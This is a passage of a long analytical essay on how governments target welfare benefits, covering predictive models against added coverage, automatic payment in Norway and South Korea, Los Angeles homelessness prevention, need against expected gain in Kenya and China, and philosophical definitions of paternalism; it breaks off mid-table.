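Money spent on prediction could instead pay for more places. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two with a formula for the share of the worst-off people that a programme finds:

share found = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) ÷ β

Here α is the programme's coverage and β is the share of the population that counts as worst-off. Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on a standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the chance that a person's predicted and true living standards both fall below their cut-offs, when the correlation between predicted and true living standards is √R².

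Suppose that a district has 1,000 households, that the programme is meant for the poorest 200, and that the model has an R² of 0.25. The programme can raise either its coverage or its R² by five percentage points:

| | Places | R² | Poorest 200 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 0.25 | 87 |
| Better model | 200 | 0.30 | 93 |
| More places | 250 | 0.25 | 102 |

Adding the 50 places reaches 15 more of the poorest households, and using the better model reaches 6 more. The model's R² would have to rise to almost 0.4 to match the additional places. The programme should therefore be willing to pay up to about two and a half times as much for the places as for the better model.

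This way of counting favours adding places because it treats serving people outside the target group as harmless. Of the 50 households added, 35 are not among the poorest 200. That may be acceptable if each place is an interview with a caseworker, but it is a more serious objection if each place is a year of cash payments.

In the model, adding places usually helps more than improving prediction when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85 and there are no more places than intended recipients. The advantage is greatest when places are very scarce, as in Los Angeles. Better prediction helps more at the extremes, when a programme replaces a lottery with its first basic model or corrects the last mistakes of a nearly perfect one. The German unemployment data fit this pattern fairly well. With an R² of only 0.15, the agency could reach three-quarters of high-risk jobseekers only by serving as many people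 as there are in the whole high-risk group, plus another 25 percent of all jobseekers.

The 2026 paper by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues adds real costs and does not assume bell curves. It simulates a cash programme using a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Assessing a household costs $13 and paying it costs $100 a year, both adjusted for local prices. The simulated programme starts with data on 20 percent of households and enough money to pay 5 percent. "Better prediction" here means collecting basic data on more households. Without that data, the programme can only guess that a household is average.

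If the aim is to reach the most households below the poverty line, an additional place does far more good than an additional survey but costs about eight times as much. These differences roughly cancel out, so the starting balance between places and surveys is about right, and a growing programme should expand both together. Under Hanna and Olken's measure, which gives more weight to the very poorest, the same programme should move money from places to surveys, and a new programme should spend much of its first money on data. The households, prices and model are the same in both cases, so the government has to decide how much more weight to give the poorest before it can tell whether better prediction is worth the money.

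## What happened when governments acted before anyone applied?

Since 1998, Norway has paid child benefit to most new parents without an application. When a newborn enters the national resident register, the welfare agency's computer system opens a claim. The agency tells the parent that the money is coming, so the parent can point out any mistake, and caseworkers check the new claims for anything odd. If nobody objects, payments start the month after the birth.

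The rules are unusually simple for a benefit. A recipient must live legally in Norway and care for a child under 18, and the agency normally pays one parent per child. Even so, Larsson and Haldar (2021), in *Can Computers Automate Welfare?*, report that in 2019, two decades after the system began, 36,583 people received the benefit automatically, while 16,840, nearly a third of the total, received it only after applying.

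Parents have to apply if the mother is not registered as living in Norway, if the child was born abroad, or if the father has received child benefit for another child. Foster parents and single parents, who can get a higher rate, must also apply. As more foreign workers moved to Norway, the system covered a smaller share of families, although the law had barely changed. Applicants also wait longer for the money and often have to apply more than once before the agency accepts that they qualify.

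The automatic route therefore works best for settled residents in traditional families, while the money matters most to families on low incomes. Larsson and Haldar call the result a "some-stop shop". Their figures do not measure take-up, because they leave out any eligible parents whom the system missed and who never applied.

### Why Norway still needs forms

Larsson and Haldar argue that an automatic system can meet any two of three goals, but not all three. The goals are to pay only people who qualify (precision), to pay everyone who qualifies (inclusion), and to let lawmakers decide who deserves help without adapting the law to what a computer can process.

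Norway chose to keep automatic payments precise and not to change the law to suit the system, so the system skips doubtful cases and those parents have to apply. Norway could instead pay everyone who looks eligible in the register and correct mistakes afterwards. Eligible parents would not have to fill in a form, but some ineligible parents would have to notice the error and return the money. Alternatively, parliament could stop paying child benefit to foreign workers. The system would then be precise and reach nearly everyone entitled to the benefit, but only because the law would no longer cover the difficult cases.

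Nobody in the paper proposes that last option, but senior Norwegian officials and business leaders have called for laws that are easier to automate. In 2016 parliament changed how the state calculates sickness and family benefits, partly to reduce officials' discretion and allow more digitalisation. Larsson and Haldar knew of no study of whether anyone lost out.

Their term "trilemma" is a bit strong for an argument that rests on one case. How sharply precision and inclusion conflict depends on the quality of the records. With better data on where foreign workers' children live, Norway could pay more families automatically without making more mistakes or changing the law. Because people can still apply with a form, the benefit remains open to everyone who qualifies, though some have to do more to get it.

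Better records would not eliminate the need for every application form, however. A Norwegian mother has to apply if she wants the father to receive the money, and the state can learn that only by asking. Estonia's online offer of family benefits at least gives the state a chance to ask parents what they want.

### Los Angeles calls people on a list

Escanuela thought a caller from Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit was a scammer. The unit relies on a prediction, with no equivalent of a birth register to draw on.

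The county links records from 11 of its agencies, covering health care, mental health care, benefits, arrests, probation and homelessness services for millions of people since 2010. The California Policy Lab, a research institute at the University of California, runs the predictive model on an anonymised copy of these records. The model scores people who have recently used county services but have not recently enrolled in homelessness services. County staff contact people drawn at random from those with the highest scores.

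People on this high-risk list become homeless at nearly 3.5 times the rate of the whole eligible group, according to California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit*. In a test on 2019 data, the list left out 61 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women who became homeless over the next 18 months. If about 7 percent of eligible people become homeless, as in the data described earlier, these figures imply roughly the following for every 1,000 of them:

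| | On the list | Not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become homeless | 27 | 43 | 70 |
| Do not become homeless | 83 | 847 | 930 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

A random list of the same length would include about 8 of the 70, so the model does far better than chance. Yet about three-quarters of the people on the list would have kept their homes without a call. The exclusion error is about 61 percent, no better than many of the proxy means tests described earlier.

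Most people on the list have also been homeless before. Of the people staff tried to contact during the pilot, about 73 percent had been flagged as homeless in benefits records in the previous five years. For many of them, the programme aims to prevent a return to homelessness.

The model missed 56 percent of the Black people who became homeless, compared with 63 percent of the white people and 65 percent of the Latino people who did. The lab decided not to even out these rates by selecting fewer Black people, on the grounds that discrimination has long put them at greater risk.

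In 2019 the list had 10,672 names and the county's ordinary prevention programmes had 2,522 participants, but only 42 people were in both groups. The overlap was small partly because the unit, unlike most ordinary programmes, considers only people with recent county records and excludes those recently enrolled in homelessness services.

### Most people on the list did not enrol

*Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff tried to contact 1,620 people between May 2022 and February 2023. Of these, 335 (21 percent) enrolled, 163 spoke to staff and declined, and the other 1,122 either could not be reached or turned out to be ineligible.

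About a third of the people who had a real choice said no (163 of 498), whereas the caseworker estimated that nine in ten accept once they believe the offer is real. The two figures may be compatible, since some of the 163 may never have believed it, but the count does not separate people who suspected a scam from people who did not want a caseworker in their lives.

The county then set up a dedicated outreach team, which sent people follow-up emails and asked other county services that knew them to help. It also cut the calls from one every three days to about one a week, mainly to make the schedule manageable, but staff also felt that frequent calls made the offer look more like a scam. From February 2023 to September 2024, enrolment rose to 35 percent, or 681 of 1,933 people. Families were easier to enrol than single adults, at 43 percent compared with 30 percent.

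The programme costs a little over $12,000 per enrolled household. Roughly half is financial help, averaging $6,469, for things like rent, debts, food and furniture. The rest pays for running the programme, including four to six months with a caseworker who has about 15 clients.

### Did the help prevent homelessness?

Blackwell and colleagues followed the 1,620 people in the pilot for 18 months. Their lead result was that enrolled people were 71 percent less likely to use a shelter or a street outreach service. They also looked for any sign of homelessness in benefits, health or homelessness-service records, which is the main outcome of the trial now under way. The difference on that measure was 14 percent, which was not statistically significant.

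| Within 18 months | Enrolled | Not enrolled (adjusted) | Difference in percentage points | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used a shelter or street outreach | 1.8% | 6.2% | 4.4 | 71% |
| Any recorded homelessness | 26.6% | 30.9% | 4.3 | 14% |

The two gaps are almost the same size in percentage points, and each comes to about 15 of the 335 enrolled people. The 71 percent looks large because few people in either group used a shelter or street outreach. More than a quarter of the people who accepted the help still had some record of homelessness afterwards.

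Even the shelter result does not show that the programme worked, because enrolment was not random. Those who enrolled were more often women, more often Black and more often in families, and had fewer past arrests. The researchers adjusted for these and many other recorded differences, but could not adjust for things the county does not record. Someone being evicted, for instance, may be harder to reach and is also more likely to become homeless. If many such people never answered the phone, those who enrolled would do better on average even if the programme had no effect.

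The other results show signs of this problem. Enrolled people had 43 percent fewer mental health crises and 42 percent fewer jail bookings, but they had also had fewer of both before the programme contacted them. Blackwell and colleagues suspect that these gaps reflect pre-existing differences between the groups.

They also compared people who had different caseworkers. During the pilot, managers assigned caseworkers at random, apart from matching on language and family type. People did better if their caseworker had a higher enrolment rate. An eviction cannot explain this, since it did not affect which caseworker a person got. But a caseworker who is good at persuading people to join may also be good at negotiating with landlords, so the result does not isolate the effect of enrolling.

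The randomised trial, which began in February 2023, should provide stronger evidence. The county contacts one randomly chosen group from the high-risk list but not the other, and the researchers compare everyone in both groups, including those who are called but never enrol. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller. If enrolling cut homelessness by 4.3 percentage points and 35 percent of the first group enrolled, the two groups would differ by only 1.5 points. The researchers therefore want about 1,000 enrolments and 18 months of follow-up, and they expect results in 2027.

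The trial will test whether being selected for a call reduces homelessness and will also track hospital stays, arrests and deaths. It cannot show whether a predictive model finds better candidates than an application process would, because everyone in both groups comes from the model's list.

If the 4.3-point difference were entirely due to the programme, the county would have to enrol about 23 households, at a cost of roughly $286,000, to prevent one case of homelessness. That figure may understate the programme's value, because the other 22 households also get help with debts and food. But for most of them the programme would be general help for people in difficulty, and the county would have to justify it on those grounds.

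### South Korea's search for people in need

South Korea has tried something similar on a national scale. In 2014 a mother and her two daughters in Songpa, a district of Seoul, took their own lives after illness, debt and the loss of income. The country then passed a law on finding people who miss out on benefits and introduced an online system to look for them. Warning signs included three consecutive months of unpaid electricity or water bills.

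By 2025 the system used 47 types of data and flagged 1.37 million people. About 64 percent of them received some support, but most of it was private. The earlier 4.3 percent approval rate covers different years and only the state's main anti-poverty benefits, so subtracting one figure from the other would be wrong.

The welfare researcher Lee looks at four of the deaths that shaped the debate, and the application form was not the only obstacle in any of them. In the Songpa case, the benefit rules took into account relatives who were supposed to support the family. In Suwon in 2022, another mother and two daughters died after falling into debt. They had not registered their address, which makes a family hard for any data system to find. In Iksan in 2025, a family had lost its benefits because of a job. Paying benefits automatically under the same rules would probably not have helped the first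 family and might not have reached the second.

Korea had already stopped requiring an application for one benefit by the time the debate began. Since April 2025 it has automatically paid an allowance of up to 220,000 won a month to disabled children whose families receive livelihood or medical benefits. The state already knew who these children were, but, as asiae.co.kr's *Disability Child Allowance Now Paid Automatically* explains, some had been missing out simply because nobody had applied.

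### From the president's remarks to a plan

In August 2025 the president went much further. He called the application requirement cruel and asked why the government did not use the information it already held, pay everyone, and let people who did not need the money return it.

Some scholars agreed that applications were left over from a time when the state could not track people's incomes and families. Others replied that the real cruelty was low benefits and strict means tests, which would remain even without applications. A middle position was to keep applications only where officials must apply a strict means test or assess something like a workplace injury. The health and welfare minister came close to this view, saying that automatic payment would start with universal benefits such as the child allowance.

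The president was right about births but less so about incomes. According to Lee, government records do not fully cover shares, untaxed earnings, people's capacity to work or even their bank details, and much of the information is out of date. In 2020 the government paid emergency relief to everybody, partly because its data were not good enough to identify those in need.

There is also evidence for a milder reform, which is to send people a letter saying "you probably qualify." The OECD surveyed people who felt they could not easily get public benefits about the reasons. In Korea, 74 percent of them said they were unsure whether they would qualify, the highest share reported. A letter would address that uncertainty directly, as long as it was right.

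### Notice or payment, for members or for everyone

*탈신청주의의 네 가지 모형 검토* (김, 오 and 최, 2026) sets out the options between requiring an application form and paying benefits fully automatically. In Korea's voluntary welfare membership scheme, members let the government analyse their income, property and age, and the government tells them which benefits they may be able to claim. The scheme had 10.2 million members in January 2025, about a fifth of the population.

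The researchers vary two things. The government can either notify people or pay them, and it can do this for members only or for everyone. This gives four models, and the first, notices to members, is roughly what Korea has now. They rated the models on ten criteria, of which these are eight:

| | Notice to members | Payment to members | Notice to everyone | Payment to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
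| Reaches people who miss out | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Reduces stigma | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Cuts administrative costs | No | Yes | Mixed | Yes |
| Leaves the decision to the person | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Protects privacy | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits public spending | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Lets people avoid a benefit that would cost them another | Yes | No | Yes | No |
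| Prevents mistaken payments | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |

The ratings are the judgement of the researchers and of people who work in the benefit system, and nobody has measured these effects. The table also makes payment to everyone look more extreme than it needs to. The researchers compared each model with a strict application system in the first three rows and with payment to everyone in the other five, so payment to everyone could not score well in those five. Some of the ratings would change with the details. If members agreed in advance to automatic payments and could cancel them, it seems harsh to say that the second model takes the decision away from them. The researchers suggest that people could have a right to refuse payments or the use of their data.

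The row about avoiding a benefit reflects a rule in Korea, where the basic pension counts as income when officials calculate a poor person's livelihood benefit. Taking the pension can reduce or stop the livelihood benefit, and some people end up with less money overall, so they have a good reason not to apply. An estimated 236,000 people qualified for the basic pension at the end of 2022 but did not receive it. It is not known how many of them had made this calculation. A partial exemption for the pension has eased the problem, but automatic payment would still remove the option of not taking the pension, unless the government fixed the rules first or let people decline.

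김 and colleagues would start with benefits that depend only on facts such as age, then move to social insurance and tax credits for workers. Korea already lets people claiming its tax credit for workers agree to automatic applications for the next two years. Anti-poverty benefits would come last, because officials need information about income, property, health and family before paying them. This order makes administrative sense, but it means automatic payment would come last for the group that includes the families whose deaths started the debate.

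### What the October laws contain

The government's plan of May 2026 broadly followed that order. asiae.co.kr's *No Need to Apply* reports that the child allowance, the parental benefit and the First Meeting Voucher for newborns would start when parents register a birth. For the basic pension and the disability pension, officials would treat information the government already holds as an application, then check whether the person qualifies. The plan also included stronger measures for families in crisis, such as letting officials apply on behalf of some households without their consent. The detection system would look for sudden changes in utility use instead of waiting for unpaid bills to pile up.

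Parliament passed six laws on 1 October 2026. 신 (2026) reports in *아동수당·부모급여·첫만남이용권 자동 지급…공포 3개월 후 시행* that they provide for automatic payment of the three family benefits and create a legal basis for moving people automatically onto the basic and disability pensions. The laws take effect three months after the government formally publishes them. Edaily's *‘알아서 주는 복지급여’ 이름은?* (2026) reports that parents will no longer have to apply for the child allowance or the parental benefit from 2027. In November the ministry opened a public contest to find an easily understood name for the new system.

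The results will therefore not be known for some time. Korea is taking much the same approach to family benefits as Norway, whose experience suggests watching the families who do not fit the register. Births abroad and disputes over which parent should get the money will still occur after a law has abolished the form. The pensions will be harder because they also depend on people's incomes.

Automatic payment also does not guarantee that the budget will be large enough. In November 2026, parents of children under two across Korea were waiting for their monthly benefits. The journalist Lee (2026), in *Child care benefits delayed across Korea as birth rate rebound drains budget*, attributes the delays to births rising faster than officials had expected. These parents had already applied and qualified. If automatic payment raises take-up, the budget will have to grow too.

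### Choosing which benefits to automate

The quality of birth records easily explains why Korea and Norway both began with child benefits. But a government that can automate a benefit still has to decide to do so, and its reasons may have little to do with data or need.

In *Automating the Bribe State*, Moynihan and Herd (2026) describe payments that the Trump administration sent shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026 to people who had bought subsidised health insurance through the federal exchanges. The administration also sent $90 each to 20 million older people, using money from a Medicare fund. Nobody had to apply, and many recipients got the money straight into their bank accounts. A letter sent with the insurance payments credited the president. Moynihan and Herd argue that the administration was meanwhile making it harder for the most vulnerable people to get help.

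About seven in ten of the insurance payments went to 13 states, which had most of the closest Senate and governor's races. Moynihan and Herd concede that this partly reflects which states use the federal exchanges. Their essay is openly hostile to the administration, and the pattern of payments does not prove that anyone chose the recipients for their votes.

Moynihan and Herd have spent years arguing for less paperwork, and they still favour more automation. They note that the United States has also used it to renew people's Medicaid coverage and, during the pandemic, to pay an expanded child tax credit. Whatever its motive, when the government uses the same method for people with private insurance but asks poorer people for more documents, it is making a political choice about whose time to save.

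## Is the quantity being predicted the need that matters?

The Los Angeles model predicts who will become homeless, and Indonesia's formula predicts how much a household consumes. Either could become more accurate without getting better at finding the people who most need help. For example, a person may be almost certain to lose their home, but $6,000 would not prevent it. A family with average consumption may have a child who needs an operation.

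There are at least five things an institution could go by. In this invented example, an office has one grant left and five people to consider:

| Basis for choosing | Who comes first |
|---|---|
| Low consumption | A widow who has eaten poorly for years |
| Risk of a bad event | A tenant on a normal wage who will probably be evicted next month |
| Expected benefit from help | A tailor whose sewing machine has broken and who could be earning again within a week |
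| Lack of capabilities | A wheelchair user on an average income who cannot get into most of the town's workplaces |
| What people say they want | A father who asks for money to bury his own mother |

The fourth basis comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in *Equality of What?* (1979) that we should compare what people are able to do and be, such as eat well, move around or take part in community life, rather than their income. A wheelchair user, for example, needs more money than other people to do the same things. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's surroundings, and argues that governments owe everyone a minimum of each.

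A formula that predicts consumption would rank the wheelchair user and an able-bodied neighbour with the same consumption as equally needy. But capabilities are hard to use for ranking people on a waiting list. Nussbaum does not think that plenty of one capability makes up for too little of another, so her list of ten capabilities doesn't show whether someone in poor health should come before someone who is afraid to leave the house.

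### Why a need seems to count for more than a want

Many people would put the widow ahead of the father because she needs the money and he only wants it. The philosopher David Wiggins gave an influential account of this difference in *Claims of Need* (1985). In the sense that matters morally, people need something if they will be harmed without it, however their circumstances might realistically and acceptably change. Unlike wanting, needing depends on the facts rather than on what a person has in mind, so a diabetic who has never heard of insulin needs it even though they can't want it.

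This helps explain why people seem obliged to meet each other's needs. Someone who can't have what they want may come to want something else, but wanting something else won't keep the diabetic alive.

Brian Barry had already objected in *Political Argument* (1965) that to say people need a thing is only to say that it is necessary for some purpose. Any moral force must come from the purpose, which is why a burglar's need for a crowbar has none. Wiggins's account answers this by fixing the purpose as avoiding harm, but then a lot depends on what counts as harm. The father may believe that a pauper's burial would disgrace his family for good. An official who calls the funeral a mere want is making a judgment about what counts as harm, and more data about the father would not show whether that judgment is right.

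Wiggins's definition also makes it harder to treat need and expected benefit as opposed, because a need is for a particular thing that would prevent the harm. A risk score estimates how likely the harm is but doesn't identify what would prevent it. If $6,000 would not save the tenancy, the tenant certainly needs something, but it may not be $6,000.

### Two households and one grant

Suppose an elderly widow lives alone on $500 a year and a shopkeeper lives alone on $900. Over the next two years, a grant would raise the widow's consumption by $100 a year and the shopkeeper's by $160, because the shopkeeper can spend part of it on stock. The grant would go to the widow if the rule is to pay the poorest, but to the shopkeeper if the rule is to pay whoever gains most.

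To settle the matter, the government needs a measure of welfare, such as the one Hanna and Olken used. Another common choice is:

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) ÷ α

Here y is consumption per person, W is its value to society, and a larger α gives more weight to the poor, as a larger ρ does in Hanna and Olken's measure. At an α of zero, W is simply y, and a dollar counts the same for everyone. The grant should go wherever it raises W more:

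| α | Rise in W if A gets the grant | Rise in W if B gets the grant | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 160 | B |
| 0.001 | 58 | 60 | B, narrowly |
| 0.002 | 33 | 23 | A |

### Who was poorest and who gained most in Kenya

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) looked for this conflict in a GiveDirectly trial covering 653 villages in western Kenya. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, the charity that also worked on Togo's programme. In randomly chosen villages, it gave every household with a thatched roof about $1,000 in three payments over eight months. That was about three-quarters of an average household's annual spending.

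Nobody can observe the same household both with and without the money, so the researchers had to estimate one or the other:

1. They used surveys of 4,749 households with thatched roofs, in villages that got the money and villages that did not. The second survey took place 9 to 31 months after payments began, or would have begun.
2. From 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and livestock, a machine-learning method predicted each household's consumption per person without the grant. A related method predicted how much the grant would raise the household's total consumption.
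3. They averaged both predictions over 21 months, so that one bad season would not make a family look permanently poor.
4. They labelled the half with the lowest predicted consumption "most deprived" and the half with the largest predicted gains "most impacted". A household could be in both.
5. They then measured what actually happened in each group, by comparing villages with and without the grants.

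The models scored only households they had not been trained on. Only 26 percent of the most impacted households were also among the most deprived, compared with the 50 percent that a random split would give.

| Average, with dollars per year adjusted for local prices | All | Most deprived half | Most impacted half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person without the grant | $729 | $503 | $911 |
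| Gain in the whole household's consumption | $310 | $247 | $405 |
| Household members | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The most impacted households gained 64 percent more than the most deprived ones but were much better off to begin with. The difference in gains is uncertain, since the preferred confidence interval includes zero. The differences were smaller for income and assets, where the data are consistent with all households gaining the same amount.

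Every household got the same grant, and the table counts each household's total gain. Counting totals is reasonable, since a grant costs the same however many people share it, but household size greatly affects the comparison. The most impacted households gained more in total than the most deprived, but by rough arithmetic they gained less per person, about $67 compared with about $83.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. On an index of food security, which includes measures such as skipped meals, the most deprived households gained about as much as the most impacted. Haushofer and colleagues prefer total spending on food, which rose about twice as much in the most impacted households as in the most deprived. But skipped meals are closer to what Wiggins means by harm, and the food security index shows little conflict between helping the poorest and doing the most good.

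### How much weight the poorest would need

The published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, concludes that paying only the most deprived is unattractive unless the government's preferences are "extremely redistributive". The researchers used the same formula for W as in the two-household example and chose the half of households where grants would raise it most. In this table, the second column applies the formula to the average consumption of the two groups:

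| α | Value of a dollar to the most deprived, relative to the most impacted | Chosen households that are among the most deprived | Chosen households that are among the most impacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 100% |
| 0.0005 | 1.2 | 43% | 79% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 54% | 68% |
| 0.0075 | 21 | 91% | 35% |
| 0.015 | About 450 | 96% | 29% |

The last two rows do look extreme. Under Hanna and Olken's more moderate measure, a dollar is worth about six times as much to the average person in the most deprived group. With a similar measure, the best programme would draw between 53 and 64 percent of its recipients from the most deprived half. A government with those values should therefore favour the poorest but not pay only them.

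In the 2022 working paper, the figures for the last two rows were 35 and 36 percent instead of 91 and 96, which made the usual practice of paying the poorest look much worse. Anyone who remembers that version will think the result is stronger than it is.

An agency would also find it hard to act on expected gains, because it would need a trial to learn from and its usual methods might predict those gains poorly. When the researchers used ordinary linear regression to choose households, the predicted gain was $816 but the actual gain was $354.

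Selecting households by expected gain is also open to an objection of principle. In the Kenyan data, the person interviewed was a widow in more than a third of the most deprived households, compared with about an eighth of the most impacted. If widows gain less because they have fewer chances to trade or borrow, selecting by gain would penalise them for lacking those chances. Haushofer and colleagues recognise this and suggest that other programmes could remove the barriers that keep such households from benefiting. They also mention a study in Niger that found no conflict between targeting deprivation and targeting impact, so the Kenyan pattern may not hold elsewhere.

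### What China's awards suggest

Few governments announce how they weigh hardship against expected benefit, but researchers can try to work it out from who gets help. Liu, Ling and Lin (2026), in *Who Is Prioritized?*, did this in September 2026 for Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit. They followed 3,102 households that were not receiving it in 2017, of which 265 were receiving it two years later. Each household got a score:

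score = household part × (1 + β₁ × predicted food gain + β₂ × predicted education gain)

The household part depends on seven traits, including income rank, household size and whether an elderly person lives there. The gains are Dibao's predicted effects on food and education spending. The researchers looked for the weights that best ranked actual recipients above other households in the same county. They then removed one element at a time, re-estimated the other weights and measured how much worse the model fitted.

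The model lost 4.4 percent of its advantage over treating all households alike when it ran without the predicted gains, and 33.6 percent when the researchers did not let it favour low incomes. Awards therefore followed current hardship much more closely than predicted gain.

That is hardly surprising, because the rules limit Dibao to households with low incomes and few assets. It doesn't show that officials considered the likely gains and set them aside. The predicted gains are also based on the same seven traits as the household part of the model, so either can substitute for the other. In counties left out of the training data, the predictions were less accurate than assuming that everyone gained the same amount.

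Dibao is also request-driven. A household that never applied looks the same in these data as one that the county turned down, so the weights partly reflect who applied. Even a perfect reconstruction would show only how China allocates the benefit, and justifying that allocation would still require something like the argument about α.

### When the survey itself is wrong

A government that defines need as low consumption still has to measure consumption. In a proxy means test, the labels (the known answers that a model learns from) are households' own reports of what they consumed. Label bias occurs when the labels are less accurate for some groups than for others.

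Suppose everyone in a village consumes goods worth 1,000 a month. In a household of two, the person who answers the survey knows what both ate. In a household of eight, the person forgets what the others bought in town and reports only 800 per person. A model trained on these answers will predict that large households are poorer and rank them ahead of small households that are just as poor. Checking the model against the same survey would not reveal the error, because the survey contains it too.

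In *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024) built proxy means tests for Tanzania and Malawi to see how much this matters. The Tanzanian data came from the experiment described in *A very poor means test?*, which randomly assigned eight versions of a consumption questionnaire to more than 4,000 households. One version was good enough to serve as a benchmark for the others. Reporting errors and unstable weights in the formula made small households more likely to be wrongly classed as not poor.

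Dietrich and colleagues also weight each mistake by how poor the household is. In a simple version of their method, the weight is the poverty line divided by the household's consumption, so missing a household at a quarter of the line counts four times as much as missing one just below it. A new model that corrects two mistakes just below the line and adds one at a quarter of it is more accurate but does more harm. By this measure, the biases accounted for up to half of the welfare lost through targeting errors in the two countries, a loss that an ordinary evaluation would have missed.

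This is compatible with the earlier finding that misreporting makes little difference when a programme targets a fixed share of the population, because the total number of mistakes can stay much the same while more of them fall on small households. Outsiders would struggle to notice this shift. Of ten public cash programmes in East Africa that use proxy means tests, only half shared information about their method, and Dietrich and colleagues found a full set of weights for just one.

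### What a request can add

Someone who lost a job on Friday can tell the benefits office on Monday, long before the next survey. A request can also reveal a priority that isn't in any register. A father's income might show that he can't afford a funeral, but not that he would rather pay for one than for a new roof.

How much a request reveals depends on what the institution asks. In Indonesia, a father's illness might have sent a family to the registration site, but the asset test would not have counted it. China's process leaves more room for such circumstances. Liu and colleagues describe how local officials visit applicants at home and talk to their neighbours, which can reveal a lost job or relatives who depend on the household. The visits also help check whether people are exaggerating. But where money or places were short, some village organisations screened people before they could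 formally apply, and the county would never have learned about the circumstances of those they screened out.

The usual reply is that requests are a poor guide because people don't know what they could have, or have learned to expect very little. Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 48.5 percent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 percent of the widows. Sen did not believe the widows were healthier. They belonged to a very deprived group and had probably come to regard poor health as normal.

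Such answers are another reason not to infer much from silence. They are a weaker reason to doubt people who do ask, because low expectations lead people to ask for too little far more often than too much. For example, a widow might ask for rice and not think to mention her cough.

A model may not avoid the problem either. Medical examinations might have found the illnesses the widows did not report, but a model trained on their answers would have predicted that widows hardly ever need a doctor.

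## When is help that nobody requested paternalistic?

Suppose a nurse visits one of the widows near Calcutta, who says her health is fine. The nurse hears the widow cough, and could examine her anyway, leave medicine on the step, or come back tomorrow and ask again. Most people would call the unwanted examination paternalistic, but they might disagree about the other two.

Philosophers disagree too, partly because they define paternalism differently. Replacing a person's judgement doesn't always involve overriding it, and definitions also differ on whether the helper's reasons matter.

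### Three definitions

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin started with a narrow definition of paternalism in his 1972 essay *Paternalism*. He described it as roughly an interference with someone's liberty of action that is justified only by the good of the person "being coerced". A law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets is a typical example.

Dworkin later dropped coercion from his definition. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Paternalism*, sets three conditions: the act must interfere with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person must not have consented to it, and the only reason for it must be that it will promote that person's welfare, interests or values. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings can therefore be acting paternalistically. The person does not have to object, because someone who doesn't know about the act has not consented to it.

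Dworkin finds the first condition the hardest to define. A father might think one of his children is bad with money, and so leave that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with. The same difficulty arises with a lot of unrequested help.

Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes in full, does not require interference in the ordinary sense. A treats B paternalistically when:

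- A aims to affect B, or matters that are B's to deal with;
- A's judgement or action takes the place of B's;
- the matter concerns B's own interests, or something else legitimately under B's control; and
- A does this because A thinks their own judgement or ability is better than B's in that matter.

An omission can be paternalistic, and people can be paternalistic without trying to benefit the person they affect. Shiffrin applies the word "paternalism" only to the treatment of competent adults, so a parent who keeps a ten-year-old away from a loud concert is not being paternalistic in her sense.

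Jonathan Quong says that we act paternalistically when we try to benefit someone at least partly because we doubt their ability to decide well (interview with Marshall, in *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*). Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, retells Quong's example of a man who has a conference paper to finish. His girlfriend expects him to watch football instead, so she offers to take him to his favourite restaurant if he finishes today. He can still watch the football, but on Quong's view she has treated him as if he couldn't look after his own interests. Quong considers this presumptively wrong between competent adults, though a strong enough reason can justify it.

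Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, objects that this places impossible demands on us if we also have a duty to reduce wrongdoing. It is hard to imagine a marriage without a few such judgements, and even harder to imagine a welfare office without them.

The definitions differ on an example from Groll. Fatima is losing her hearing because she goes to loud concerts without earplugs, and she ignores her doctors. Her friend Rob hides the keys to his own car so that she can't drive to the next one. Under Quong's definition, this is paternalistic if Rob doubts her judgement. Under Shiffrin's, it is paternalistic if Rob thinks he is the better judge of what Fatima should do about her hearing, but probably not if he just doesn't want to help her harm herself. Under Dworkin's, it is doubtful that Rob is being paternalistic, because Fatima had no right to the car. An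 agency that decides how to spend a discretionary budget is often in Rob's position.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Joel Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism is mainly about when interference is justified. John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a soft paternalist will hold him back to find out whether he knows about the danger, but will let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist will sometimes stop him even then.

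Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, quotes Feinberg's view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it needs to step in temporarily to find out whether the conduct is voluntary. Coons and Weber note in their 2013 book *Paternalism* that Feinberg questioned whether this "soft" paternalism was paternalism at all. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, argues that the principled objections to hard paternalism fail, as a step towards showing that it can be acceptable and even required.

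### Five cases

The table applies the three definitions to five kinds of help, none of which the philosophers had in mind:

| Case | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong |
|---|---|---|---|
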